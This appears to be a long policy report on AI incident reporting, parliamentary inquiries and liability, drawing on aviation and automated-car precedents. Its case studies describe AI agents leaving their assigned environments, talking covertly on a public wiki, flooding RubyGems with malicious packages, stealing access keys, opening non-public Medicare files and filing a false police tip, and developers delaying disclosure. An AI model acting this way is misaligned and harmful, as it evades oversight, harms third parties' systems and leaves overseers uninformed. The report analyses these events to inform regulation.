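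Legislators mostly used the resignation to promote bills they were already working on. Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, said on television that Coxon's posts were "highly concerning", and Lieu cited them as another reason to pass his AI Kill Switch Act.

The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon with bringing Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune together on a bill that would let regulators require tests and block dangerous models. This is hard to believe, because the article appeared only four days after Coxon resigned and Cruz was already working on legislation. The resignation may have made it easier for senators to support the bill in public, but it did not give them a particular event to ask Anthropic about.

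### The German wiki

Outside researchers gave legislators much more specific information that month. Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd of the Nightingale Collective had found the wiki posts in late August while looking for signs of unauthorised agent activity. About half of the usernames seemed to refer to OpenAI, and public server logs pointed to Microsoft data centres that OpenAI sometimes uses, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. The researchers also found evidence that OpenAI employees had visited the site after the agents' activity, suggesting that people at the company already knew about it.

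OpenAI first said it could not respond properly because Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it their report. It acknowledged the episode the next day and, according to SiliconANGLE, explained that it had historically treated misalignment as a research question to discuss in publications. It had handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident because the agents had compromised another company's systems.

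OpenAI did report the incident to one authority, the European Commission, which confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when it arrived (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*). If the report arrived before 4 September, European officials knew about an incident that OpenAI had left out of its reply to House members. If it arrived later, the researchers' findings may have prompted it. Representative Pat Ryan, a New York Democrat who had signed the House members' letter, promised hearings if his party won the House, which it did in November.

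### More websites and the RubyGems attack

After the researchers published their data, others could look for the same traces elsewhere. Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that by 9 September, six groups of investigators had found activity on more than ten other sites. The investigators matched usernames and strings of text from the wiki, or looked for agents working on the same obscure questions, such as cancer rates in Iowa. One of the sites was a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher set up in 2008.

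OpenAI said its review had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face incident. It did not say how many sites its agents had used or whether it was contacting the owners. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, said OpenAI had not contacted him.

Two days later the Nightingale Collective reported a more serious case. In May someone had flooded RubyGems, which distributes software written in the Ruby programming language, with malicious packages. RubyGems' security team had announced the attack on 12 May without knowing who was behind it. The team removed more than 500 packages and closed new registrations for four days, according to Dünya's *OpenAI ajanları sınırı aştı 500'den fazla zararlı paket kaldırıldı*.

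The researchers noticed that hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names or author fields. The agents had also opened 49 of the same files as the agents on the German wiki, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*. People in the RubyGems community told the researchers that OpenAI had never told the service about its role. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, though it described their tasks as benign.

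Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, offers two explanations for the four months of silence. Either OpenAI could not tell from its own logs that it was responsible, or it knew and chose not to contact RubyGems. If it did not know, a reporting period that starts at discovery would not have begun until September.

Both RubyGems and Hugging Face detected the attacks on them without outside help. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026). But neither could identify the developer from its own records. The Nightingale Collective could identify the developer in the RubyGems case because it compared the traces with those on the wiki.

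### Limits of outside evidence

Researchers can find only what agents leave in public. They could not have seen the visa applications or the police tip, which went into closed government systems. Even on the wiki, they had the agents' messages but not their written reasoning, which they said would have revealed much more about the agents' motives, according to Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*.

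Attribution is also uncertain. The investigators' counts of affected sites ranged from about ten to 23, and Reuters could not verify every claim. Volunteers had not traced most of the newly found sites to any company, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). RubyGems said its data could not prove that AI agents had made the packages, though OpenAI's confirmation largely settled that question. A legislator who accuses the wrong company makes the rest of the letter easy for it to dismiss, so uncertain findings are better put as questions.

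Outsiders can exaggerate an incident without meaning to. Researcher Kenneth DeGraff found that agents had used other people's access keys to get data from an FBI crime-statistics service, which sounds like an attack on the FBI. According to *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026), the researchers stressed that the agents had not entered a private database.

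### Limits of insiders' evidence

Employees can see what happens inside a company, but outsiders often cannot check their accounts. Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they wanted to investigate the wiki episode closely but met resistance, including from the company's legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false. Reporters cannot easily settle that dispute, but a committee could use the employees' account to decide which records to request, subpoena the messages from those weeks, and question the people who wrote them.

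Employees who speak out also risk losing their unvested shares, which they normally forfeit if they leave or lose their jobs. OpenAI's changes in 2024 protected only shares that had already vested. The unvested shares could be worth a great deal, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026. Confidentiality agreements also remain in force. The federal bill would not change this for employees who speak to journalists, because it mainly protects reports to the government and within the company.

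Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret. In the RubyGems attack, the agents tried to steal users' access keys through a flaw that RubyGems did not fix until July. If an employee had published the agents' logs in May, criminals could have used the same flaw for two months. RubyGems needed those details immediately, and OpenAI could have shared them privately as soon as it knew.

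## Parliaments questioning developers based abroad

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI, its senior executives and most likely the agent's logs were in the United States, so Australia's parliament could ask the company for an explanation but had little power to compel one.

### The Australian inquiry

The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence ran the main inquiry. Both houses of parliament set up the committee on 20 August 2026, after the opposition proposed it and the Labor government agreed (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, *From patchwork to playbook*, 2026). Labor MP Jo Briskey chaired the 12-member committee, which covered subjects from national security to copyright.

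The committee was set up before anyone in the government knew about the Medicare incident, so it was not a response to the incident. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident on 24 September, ten days after the committee's deadline for written submissions.

Sam Altman declined to appear before the Australian inquiry. He sent Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who flew from the United States for a hearing in Sydney on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reported that the committee had called Kwon, but there are no reports of a formal summons, so he probably came voluntarily.

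A separate Senate inquiry into AI and data centres had asked Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei in writing to appear on 1 October, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). Neither seems to have attended.

### What Kwon told the committee

Kwon apologised and said OpenAI should have told the affected parties much sooner. He said it had delayed because it wanted to establish more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported that he also said OpenAI's staff had seen the incident as a technical matter and wanted to deal with technical staff rather than ministers.

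Members also asked about Altman, who had met Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles in early September without mentioning the incident. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*, Kwon said Altman had not known about it, although others in the company had. Kwon's answer was on the public record, but the committee had no internal messages to check it against.

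Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare incident if OpenAI had not reported it. He said the company now monitored models in real time during tests and would notify affected parties before it fully understood an incident. The week before, OpenAI had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours.

By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents, Information Age reported. This suggests that OpenAI's agents had affected many more outsiders than its published cases described, though Representative Casar had requested a different figure, the number of boundary violations. The company was still searching about 50 petabytes of records, which cost more than $500,000 a day.

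Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. He added that Anthropic would report any misaligned activity "within a matter of days, or sooner". The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip nine days after Anthropic found it.

In The Point's *AI Select Committee*, Darcie Newland of the Working with Women Alliance complained that members at the hearing had let AI companies advertise and had ignored harms such as fabricated sexual images. One opposition MP asked Kwon for a 60-second "elevator pitch" on the benefits of AI. Still, Kwon gave more direct answers than Australian legislators had received before. In 2024 a Senate committee complained that large technology companies had avoided its questions, according to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta,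 and Google LLMs as High Risk*.

### The reach of a summons

Australian parliamentary committees can normally summon witnesses and demand documents. Under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, either house can punish defiance with up to six months in prison or a fine. The maximum fine is A$5,000 for a person and A$25,000 for a company, which is less than OpenAI was spending each hour on its search of old records.

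These powers are of little use against someone who stays in California. Australian officials cannot arrest anyone there, and an American court would be very unlikely to enforce a foreign parliament's summons. The committee could summon OpenAI's staff in Australia, but a local policy manager might have no access to the agents' logs. It could also order an Australian subsidiary to produce documents. The subsidiary would usually have to hand over only what it held or controlled, which might not include its parent's records.

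Once Kwon landed in Sydney, the committee could in principle have ordered him to produce documents, but he could have left the country before either house voted on a penalty. Such an order would also have given other executives a good reason not to travel to Australia. Anthropic's witnesses spoke by video link, so the Australian parliament would have struggled to punish them if they had given false answers.

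Kwon testified in public, and there are no reports of a private session. A private session might have helped if members had wanted technical details of the attack.

### Mark Zuckerberg and the British and Canadian committees

British and Canadian legislators had already tested these limits when they tried to question Facebook. In March 2018 the House of Commons committee on digital affairs asked Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, to testify about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. He sent his chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, who left dozens of questions unanswered. The committee then warned that it would summon Zuckerberg the next time he entered the United Kingdom.

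In November the committee invited legislators from eight other countries to a joint hearing in London. Zuckerberg again declined to attend, so they questioned Richard Allan, a Facebook vice president, who sat beside the empty chair left for Zuckerberg.

A Canadian parliamentary committee went further in May 2019 and issued summonses to Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer. Both ignored the summonses and sent two policy staff to the hearing in Ottawa. Committee members responded with a summons that would apply if either executive came to Canada, but it lapsed no later than September, when parliament was dissolved for an election.

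Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to the US Congress in April 2018 and answered questions from leaders of the European Parliament that May. The European Parliament couldn't compel him to appear, but Facebook had hundreds of millions of European users and a strict new EU privacy law was about to take effect.

The British committee had more success getting documents. Ted Kramer, the founder of an app company that was suing Facebook in California, visited London in November 2018. Through the lawsuit, he had access to internal Facebook emails that the court had sealed. The Commons sent an officer to his hotel with an order to hand them over. Officials later escorted him to Parliament and warned him that he could be fined or imprisoned, and he gave them the files. The committee published about 250 pages in December, including emails about which companies had kept special access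 to users' data.

The committee obtained the emails because someone with access to them happened to be in London. A parliament could try to obtain an agent's logs the same way, from a former OpenAI employee or an outside investigator who was visiting with copies. But the visitor could face serious legal trouble at home, as Kramer did when the California judge demanded an explanation. After one such seizure, people with sensitive records would probably stop travelling with them.

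### Documents from the Australian government

OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Australian committee written submissions arguing for changes to copyright law. OpenAI does not appear to have given the committee the agent's logs or internal messages about the delay.

Parliament got its best documents on the Medicare incident from its own government. On 23 November the minister responsible for Medicare's operator, Services Australia, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used them to reconstruct what happened after OpenAI reported the incident:

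| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Staff find the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, tell the Australian Signals Directorate (the government's cyber intelligence agency) and take the portal offline |
| 17 September | The agency's security chief briefs advisers to the minister, Katy Gallagher |
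| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |

According to the same account, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. OpenAI therefore took at most 55 days to detect the incident and at least 29 more to report it. A 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August would have required a report by 15 August, almost four weeks before the email. After the email, the Australian government took nine days to tell its prime minister, so a reporting law would also need to name an office that reads reports immediately and passes them on.

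The messages also show that the security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the incident unless both sides agreed. Officials may have wanted time to secure the portal, but this arrangement could also have let the government delay the news.

The committee could not have answered every question about the agent's actions from the government's documents. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials, but Dinheiro Vivo later reported that the agent had done so. The committee would have needed the logs, or an independent examination of the server, to find out whether it had.

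### Bargaining power

Kwon had commercial reasons to make the trip. OpenAI and Anthropic were both awaiting clearance for large Australian data centres where they had agreed to be the main buyers of computing power. OpenAI had signed a memorandum with the data centre company NEXTDC for a site in Sydney, according to documents from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026).

Kwon had been courting the Australian government for more than a year. PM&C, the prime minister's department, released an email seeking a meeting with him in June 2025 to discuss data centres and a customised ChatGPT for citizens. The Department of Finance's *Ministerial Meeting Brief* describes him as leading OpenAI's negotiations on partnerships with other countries. The brief was for a meeting that September with Gallagher, who was handling the Medicare incident a year later.

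A parliament can make these deals harder by changing the law, delaying funding or giving opponents a public platform. The government can refuse permits and contracts, or make cooperation a condition of them. Bad publicity also matters when the public is already wary. The Straits Times reported that in an August survey by JWS Research, 44% of Australians saw AI mainly as a risk and 17% as an opportunity.

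Governments also depend on developers. Australia wanted the investment, and its cybersecurity agencies wanted developers to train models locally so that the government could gain "access and influence". A government that needs a company's data centres may hesitate to punish it. The US government can also limit what another country can demand from developers. In June it restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, and the Australian committee later heard that such controls could affect Australia's supply of advanced AI, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

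A small country would have less than Australia to offer or withhold. It could gain some of the same advantages by acting with other countries, as the legislators at the 2018 Facebook hearing tried to do. The European Union has gone further and can fine developers a share of their worldwide turnover for refusing to provide information.

### Help from US authorities

American authorities can compel evidence from OpenAI, but most of their channels for sharing it are for police and regulators rather than parliaments. Under a mutual assistance treaty, Australian police can ask the US Justice Department to obtain records or testimony for a criminal case. In October, Australian officials were considering whether the Medicare hack had broken the law. Mutual assistance requests often take months, and a parliamentary committee cannot make one.

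A newer agreement lets Australian police demand electronic data directly from American service providers in serious criminal cases. It bars them from targeting US persons, including American companies, so it would be little help in getting OpenAI's own logs.

A US court can order someone to provide evidence for use in a foreign "tribunal". In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the Supreme Court allowed this for a competition case before the European Commission, partly because the Commission could rule on the case. An inquiry that only makes recommendations probably would not qualify.

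The FTC can share confidential evidence with foreign law enforcement agencies and collect evidence for them, mainly in cases of consumer deception. Australia's consumer regulator could therefore ask about the FTC's investigation of OpenAI, but it would have to keep the answers confidential.

Cooperation with Congress could produce more public evidence. An Australian committee could send questions to a congressional committee chair, who could subpoena OpenAI and publish its answers. American chairs have no obligation to help, but the new Democratic chairs may want much of the same information.

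If OpenAI followed the federal guidance of October 2026 and gave Services Australia timelines and transcripts, parliament could also ask the Australian government for copies, as Payman did with the emails. The government might still refuse. It published the 18 recommendations of its rapid review of the incident but not the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

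### Plans for an Australian law

The committee sent Albanese its early advice in a letter on 12 October. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted developers to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. Critics accused the government of vetting the letter, which led to a dispute over the committee's independence, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026).

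On 10 November Albanese announced that Australia would require AI companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. A new AI safety regulator would evaluate models and impose significant penalties, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The rapid review had recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines. Accepting the review's recommendations did not create a duty to report, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out. The government planned to introduce a bill in 2027.

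OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Kwon said OpenAI had been trying to devise its own disclosure standard while the Australian cases came to light, and that a law could provide one.

The committee had delivered its final report by 24 November, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The report's 46 recommendations include clear reporting deadlines and outside evaluators with "employee-like access" to a developer's systems. These evaluators could see records that the committee had no way to obtain from OpenAI.

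Australia can most easily insist on evaluators when a company trains its models in Australia, but OpenAI ran the agent in the Medicare incident from abroad. The committee suggested that developers training elsewhere could meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. For OpenAI, that would mean CAISI, the network's American member, which cannot compel a developer to take part.

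## Liability, confidentiality and the lessons of aviation and automated cars

Australia's planned law will have to settle how regulators, prosecutors and injured parties may use a developer's report. As Hoefer points out, a candid report may explain what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew at the time and which safeguards fell short. Other developers need that information to prevent similar failures, and plaintiffs and prosecutors need it to prove what the company knew and when.

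A full account of OpenAI's decision of 27 June would describe what the on-call staff saw and why they advised that the test could go on. Other developers might then stop any test in which agents find an unplanned way to talk to one another. But if Hugging Face ever sued for negligence, it would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that the harm was foreseeable. A note from two weeks before the break-in describing the agents' message board would help Hugging Face show both.

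### Investigations run through lawyers

A company that expects a lawsuit has reason to put less in writing, or to have its lawyers commission the documents. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), tax officials wanted questionnaires in which a drug company's managers had told its lawyer about payments to foreign officials. The Supreme Court let the company withhold the questionnaires under attorney-client privilege, because the managers had given the information so that the lawyer could advise the company. A related rule, the work-product doctrine, protects documents that a party prepares because it expects litigation. Neither rule protects the underlying facts, and both bind Congress less than a court.

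After a security breach, companies often run two investigations. *Cyber Reporting Considerations* (2025), by the law firm Wiley, suggests that lawyers direct one, which deals with legal and regulatory questions in anticipation of litigation, while the other proceeds in the normal course of business. Target ran two such investigations after hackers stole the card details of about 40 million customers in 2013, and a federal judge let it withhold most of the documents from the lawyers' investigation.

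Capital One tried to withhold a report on a 2019 data breach from customers who were suing it, but failed. The breach had exposed data on about 100 million Americans, and the bank's lawyers brought in the security company Mandiant to investigate. But the bank already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work, first paid for the investigation from an ordinary business budget, and gave the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant. A judge concluded that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit, and ordered the bank to hand it over.

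Rulings like this encourage lawyers to restrict who sees a report and what it contains. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed lawyers, insurers and investigators for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), which found that lawyers often told forensic firms not to recommend improvements, and sometimes not to write a final report. The engineers who have to fix the system may therefore never read a full explanation of why it failed.

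AI developers face the same choice. The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA advises them to prepare an after-action report, and to record why they restarted an agent and what remaining risk they accepted. A plaintiff would want that record. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the new federal definitions to shape insurance questionnaires and discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side hands over evidence. An engineer who calls something a "control incident" in an email may be creating evidence, so a cautious lawyer might suggest a vaguer term.

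Sharing a privileged analysis with the government can also end the privilege. In *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a party who gives privileged documents to prosecutors cannot withhold them from an opponent in a private lawsuit. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so their lawyers have good reason to leave investigators' conclusions out of a voluntary report to CAISI unless a statute preserves the privilege. The guidance nonetheless calls for an explanation of what the agents did.

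The auditors that companies agreed to hire under the White House accord could produce evidence that is harder to protect from disclosure. An auditor's routine findings probably won't be privileged, because they are not made to provide legal advice. Companies may therefore press auditors to write less frankly.

### Confidential reports in aviation

This conflict arose in American aviation in the 1970s. In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an ambiguous clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots but had no routine way to warn other airlines. On 1 December a TWA crew made the same mistake and flew into the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

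The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a programme for reporting near-misses in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess their errors to the agency that could suspend their licences, so a year later the FAA had NASA, which has no power over pilots, collect the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works in four steps:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA a report about an unsafe situation.
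2. NASA analysts read it and may call the reporter for more details.
3. They remove identifying information and return the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, which serves as proof of filing.
4. NASA puts many of the anonymised reports in a public database, and alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards.

The FAA may not use a report made to NASA to punish anyone, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the agency learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it will waive the penalty if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The person must also have had no other violation on record in the previous five years, and must have reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

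The system has received about two million reports, lately around 100,000 a year, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

The phrase "should have known" would be valuable in an AI reporting law because it would give developers a reason to monitor their agents closely. Under a ten-day deadline that ran only from discovery, Anthropic would have qualified for protection over the false Philadelphia tip, because it told the police nine days after finding it. Under the FAA's wording, officials could also ask whether Anthropic should have noticed the tip in the 72 days before it did. OpenAI would have missed the deadline in the Medicare case under either wording, because its security team had recorded the incident at least 29 days before the company wrote to the Australian government.

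A separate programme covers violations by airlines themselves. The FAA normally does not fine an airline that reports a violation before the agency finds out about it, stops it immediately and carries out a repair plan that the agency accepts. This programme is probably a better model for AI developers than the scheme for pilots. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had a strong incentive to disclose the German wiki episode, because it would have lost its protection once the researchers published.

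These promises exist alongside compulsory reports. Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and of certain serious incidents, such as an in-flight fire or a flight control system failure. Federal law bars litigants from using the board's conclusions about an accident as evidence in a suit for damages, but they can use its investigators' factual reports. The board can therefore say frankly what it thinks went wrong without deciding who has to pay damages.

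### Crash reports for automated cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) took a stricter approach to automated cars. In June 2021 it ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance. They had to report a serious crash within one day of learning of it and update the report after ten days. NHTSA later extended the one-day deadline to five days. The order does not offer companies relief from penalties in return for reporting.

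A crash counted as serious under the original order if the system had been in use within 30 seconds of the impact and at least one of these things happened:

- someone died or went to hospital
- a vehicle needed towing
- an airbag inflated
- the crash involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

Operators of fully automated vehicles had to report less serious crashes monthly. A company can apply most of these tests without deciding whether its software was at fault.

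NHTSA publishes data from the reports. Its first release, in June 2022, covered 130 crashes of automated vehicles and 392 crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of which involved Teslas. However, companies can ask the agency to withhold their description of what happened. Tesla has routinely done this, so readers may learn where and when a Tesla crashed but little about why.

### The Cruise case

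On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day but left out the dragging. More than 100 employees already knew about it, according to an investigation that Cruise later commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Staff had intended to let officials see it on video, but internet problems disrupted playback in some meetings and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left it out of a follow-up report to NHTSA.

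| Authority | Date | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | October 2023 | Suspension of its permits for driverless cars |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 penalty |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of additional reporting |
| US Justice Department | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year agreement to defer prosecution |

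In its agreement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. The fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company that had cost General Motors more than $10 billion. Losing its permits hurt Cruise much more. It took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

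A complete report would almost certainly have done Cruise less harm, since another driver had caused the first collision. But the motor vehicles department said it had learned of the dragging only from another government agency. The incident also involved a seriously injured victim, an emergency crew and a video, whereas a developer whose agent fills in a public web form may have the only evidence that something went wrong, and so may think it has a better chance of keeping the incident secret.

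Cruise published the law firm's findings in January 2024. It could have tried to keep them privileged, as companies usually do, and the public would then have known much less about how the omission happened.

### What carries over to AI

The most useful idea from aviation is to separate the people who collect reports from those who punish. CAISI has no enforcement powers, so it could play a role similar to NASA's. The Super Intelligence Force would be a poor choice while the FTC chair is one of its leaders.

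Anonymity would protect developers much less than it protects pilots. The Mitiga co-founder estimated that there were roughly 30 disclosed incidents from four developers between July and October 2026, a rate of about 90 a year, compared with 100,000 aviation reports. Once NASA removes a pilot's name from an account of a missed altitude, thousands of other pilots could have written it. But anyone who follows the subject would recognize OpenAI in an account of 700 agents attacking a host of AI models, even if CAISI removed the company's name. A developer therefore needs legal limits on how others may use its report.

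Anonymity could still protect individual employees, even though readers would guess the company. OpenAI has thousands of employees, and an engineer there could report an ignored alert to an outside body without revealing who wrote the report. This would help some employees whom whistleblower laws do not cover, although the company might identify the author if only two or three people knew the details.

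NHTSA's simple tests would be harder to copy, because there is no settled list of reportable AI incidents. It is easy to tell whether an airbag inflated, but people can disagree about whether an agent's action was "significant". Officials could choose clearer tests, such as whether an agent reached a system outside its assigned environment, used credentials it had not been given, or switched off a monitor. The visa forms would meet the first test, and the Hugging Face attack would meet the first two. The early messages in OpenAI's software repository might meet none, because the agents were allowed to use the repository, so this list could miss one of the year's most important warnings.

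California could also suspend Cruise's permits, but American AI developers don't need a permit to train or run a model. A regulator that caught a developer filing an incomplete report would rely mainly on fines, and those fines would need to be far larger than Cruise's to matter to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Another difficulty is that the FAA's promises exclude crimes. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude has usually broken only an aviation rule, but an AI agent that breaks into a server has done something that would be a crime if a person did it deliberately. The developer may well be innocent because it didn't intend the break-in, but its lawyers could not be sure of that when deciding whether to report. An AI reporting scheme would therefore have to state clearly whether such cases qualify for protection.

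### Near-misses and GovAI's proposals

According to Hoefer, the AI governance think tank GovAI proposes in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that reporting regimes cover near-misses and that governments find ways to encourage candid, early reports. These proposals depend on each other because a near-miss normally leaves no victim and no trace outside the company. A regulator would therefore struggle to punish a developer for hiding one, so the developer needs some other reason to report it.

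Hoefer argues that such reports could together show which failures recur, which safeguards catch them, and which alarming events in tests rarely lead to harm. Insurers could use this evidence to judge which controls reduce risk. Developers could benefit too, because evidence that a behaviour is harmless would be a good argument against regulating it.

A safe harbour is the obvious form of protection, and the 2022 law on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure contains a fairly detailed one. Once CISA's reporting rule takes effect, a required report will have these protections:

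- Nobody can sue a company for submitting it.
- Litigants cannot obtain it or use it as evidence, and the same goes for drafts written solely to prepare it.
- Submitting it does not waive attorney-client privilege or trade secret protection.
- Federal, state and local agencies generally cannot base enforcement on information they obtained only from the report.

A court can still obtain the company's logs and ordinary messages, because they existed independently of the report. A company that stays silent until CISA subpoenas it loses much of the protection.

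A law like that would suit the Hugging Face case reasonably well. OpenAI could have reported the June alert without giving a plaintiff a signed account of its mistakes, and Hugging Face could still have sued later and demanded the staff's messages. Representative Moran's bill also combines a duty to report some near-misses with limits on how officials may use the reports.

Protecting reports can hinder enforcement. If an agency learns from a protected report that a developer has been reckless, it may have to rebuild its case from other evidence or drop the matter. A developer might also report everything so that awkward facts are protected. Limiting the protection to the report itself mostly solves this second problem, because a court could still order the company to produce the original log after the company had reported its contents to CISA.

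### The proposal of 12 November 2026

The Super Intelligence Force considered a looser kind of protection at its November meeting. It encouraged agencies to hold back from enforcement after certain cyber incidents, but accounts differ on which companies would benefit.

An unnamed official told Bloomberg that agencies should limit liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents, according to Shorouk News's *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* (2026). The official said that agencies' existing enforcement standards might be out of date and could discourage companies from sharing important information. Bloomberg saw this as a change of approach, because in October the Force had warned developers of unspecified consequences for failing to report.

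Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies that suffer attacks in which AI overwhelms their defences. It quotes a passage from the task force's statement that refers to "organizations that only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place". That wording fits a bank or hospital whose defences have fallen behind, but not a developer whose own agent has escaped.

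CNA's account of the statement also supports Geller's reading, because it connects relief from legal consequences with critical infrastructure operators rather than AI developers. Geller is therefore very likely right. In the Hugging Face case, the relief would have helped Hugging Face, the company under attack, rather than OpenAI. A developer could qualify if someone used AI to break into its systems.

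The Force's recommendation is also weaker than a safe harbour. An agency can change its mind about enforcement, and its restraint would not stop state attorneys general or customers from suing. It is unclear how the relief would work. Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump busca que bancos y* (2026) notes that the statement did not specify which sectors would have to report or whether reporting would be voluntary. The White House's next statement, on 3 December, does not seem to have mentioned liability relief, judging by CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

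Developers can already hope for some leniency in a criminal case. Under a Justice Department policy, its criminal division generally declines to charge a company that reports its own misconduct promptly and before the government finds out, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. The department's AI task force could explain in its planned guidance how the policy applies when an AI agent acts without instructions.

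### The 2015 information-sharing act

Companies already have legal protection for sharing some technical details of an attack. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets them monitor their own networks for threats and share threat information with the government and one another. CNA notes that such monitoring might otherwise break rules on wiretapping and surveillance.

The act protects a company from lawsuits over monitoring and sharing that follow its rules. It also exempts the sharing from antitrust law, exempts the shared information from disclosure under public-records laws and preserves any legal privilege. Officials generally cannot use what a company shares to regulate its lawful activities. In return, the company must remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat before sharing.

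These protections would have been useful in the RubyGems attack. If OpenAI knew what its agents were doing, it could have sent RubyGems the malicious packages' names and described the flaw through which the agents tried to steal access keys. RubyGems could not have sued OpenAI for sharing that information in accordance with the act, but it could still have sued over the attack itself.

But the act covers threats to computer security, so it is of little use in many control incidents. Anthropic's visa forms, for example, involved no flaw and no malicious code. The act would also be poorly suited to explanations of why staff let a test continue or how a model's training had rewarded bad behaviour, although developers could learn a great deal from both.

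Congress has repeatedly extended the act for short periods. It lapsed in October 2025 during a government shutdown and returned in November. Earlier in 2026, companies expected its protection to last only through September, according to the Open Legal Blog Archive. CyberEyeQ reported in October that a later extension had moved the expiry date to 11 December, so the act was still in force in early December 2026. Infobae points out that the Force did not say whether its liability relief was meant to extend or replace the act.

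If the act lapsed, companies could still share most threat information, but their lawyers would have to check each disclosure against privacy, antitrust and surveillance law, which takes time during an attack.

### Hawley's case for liability

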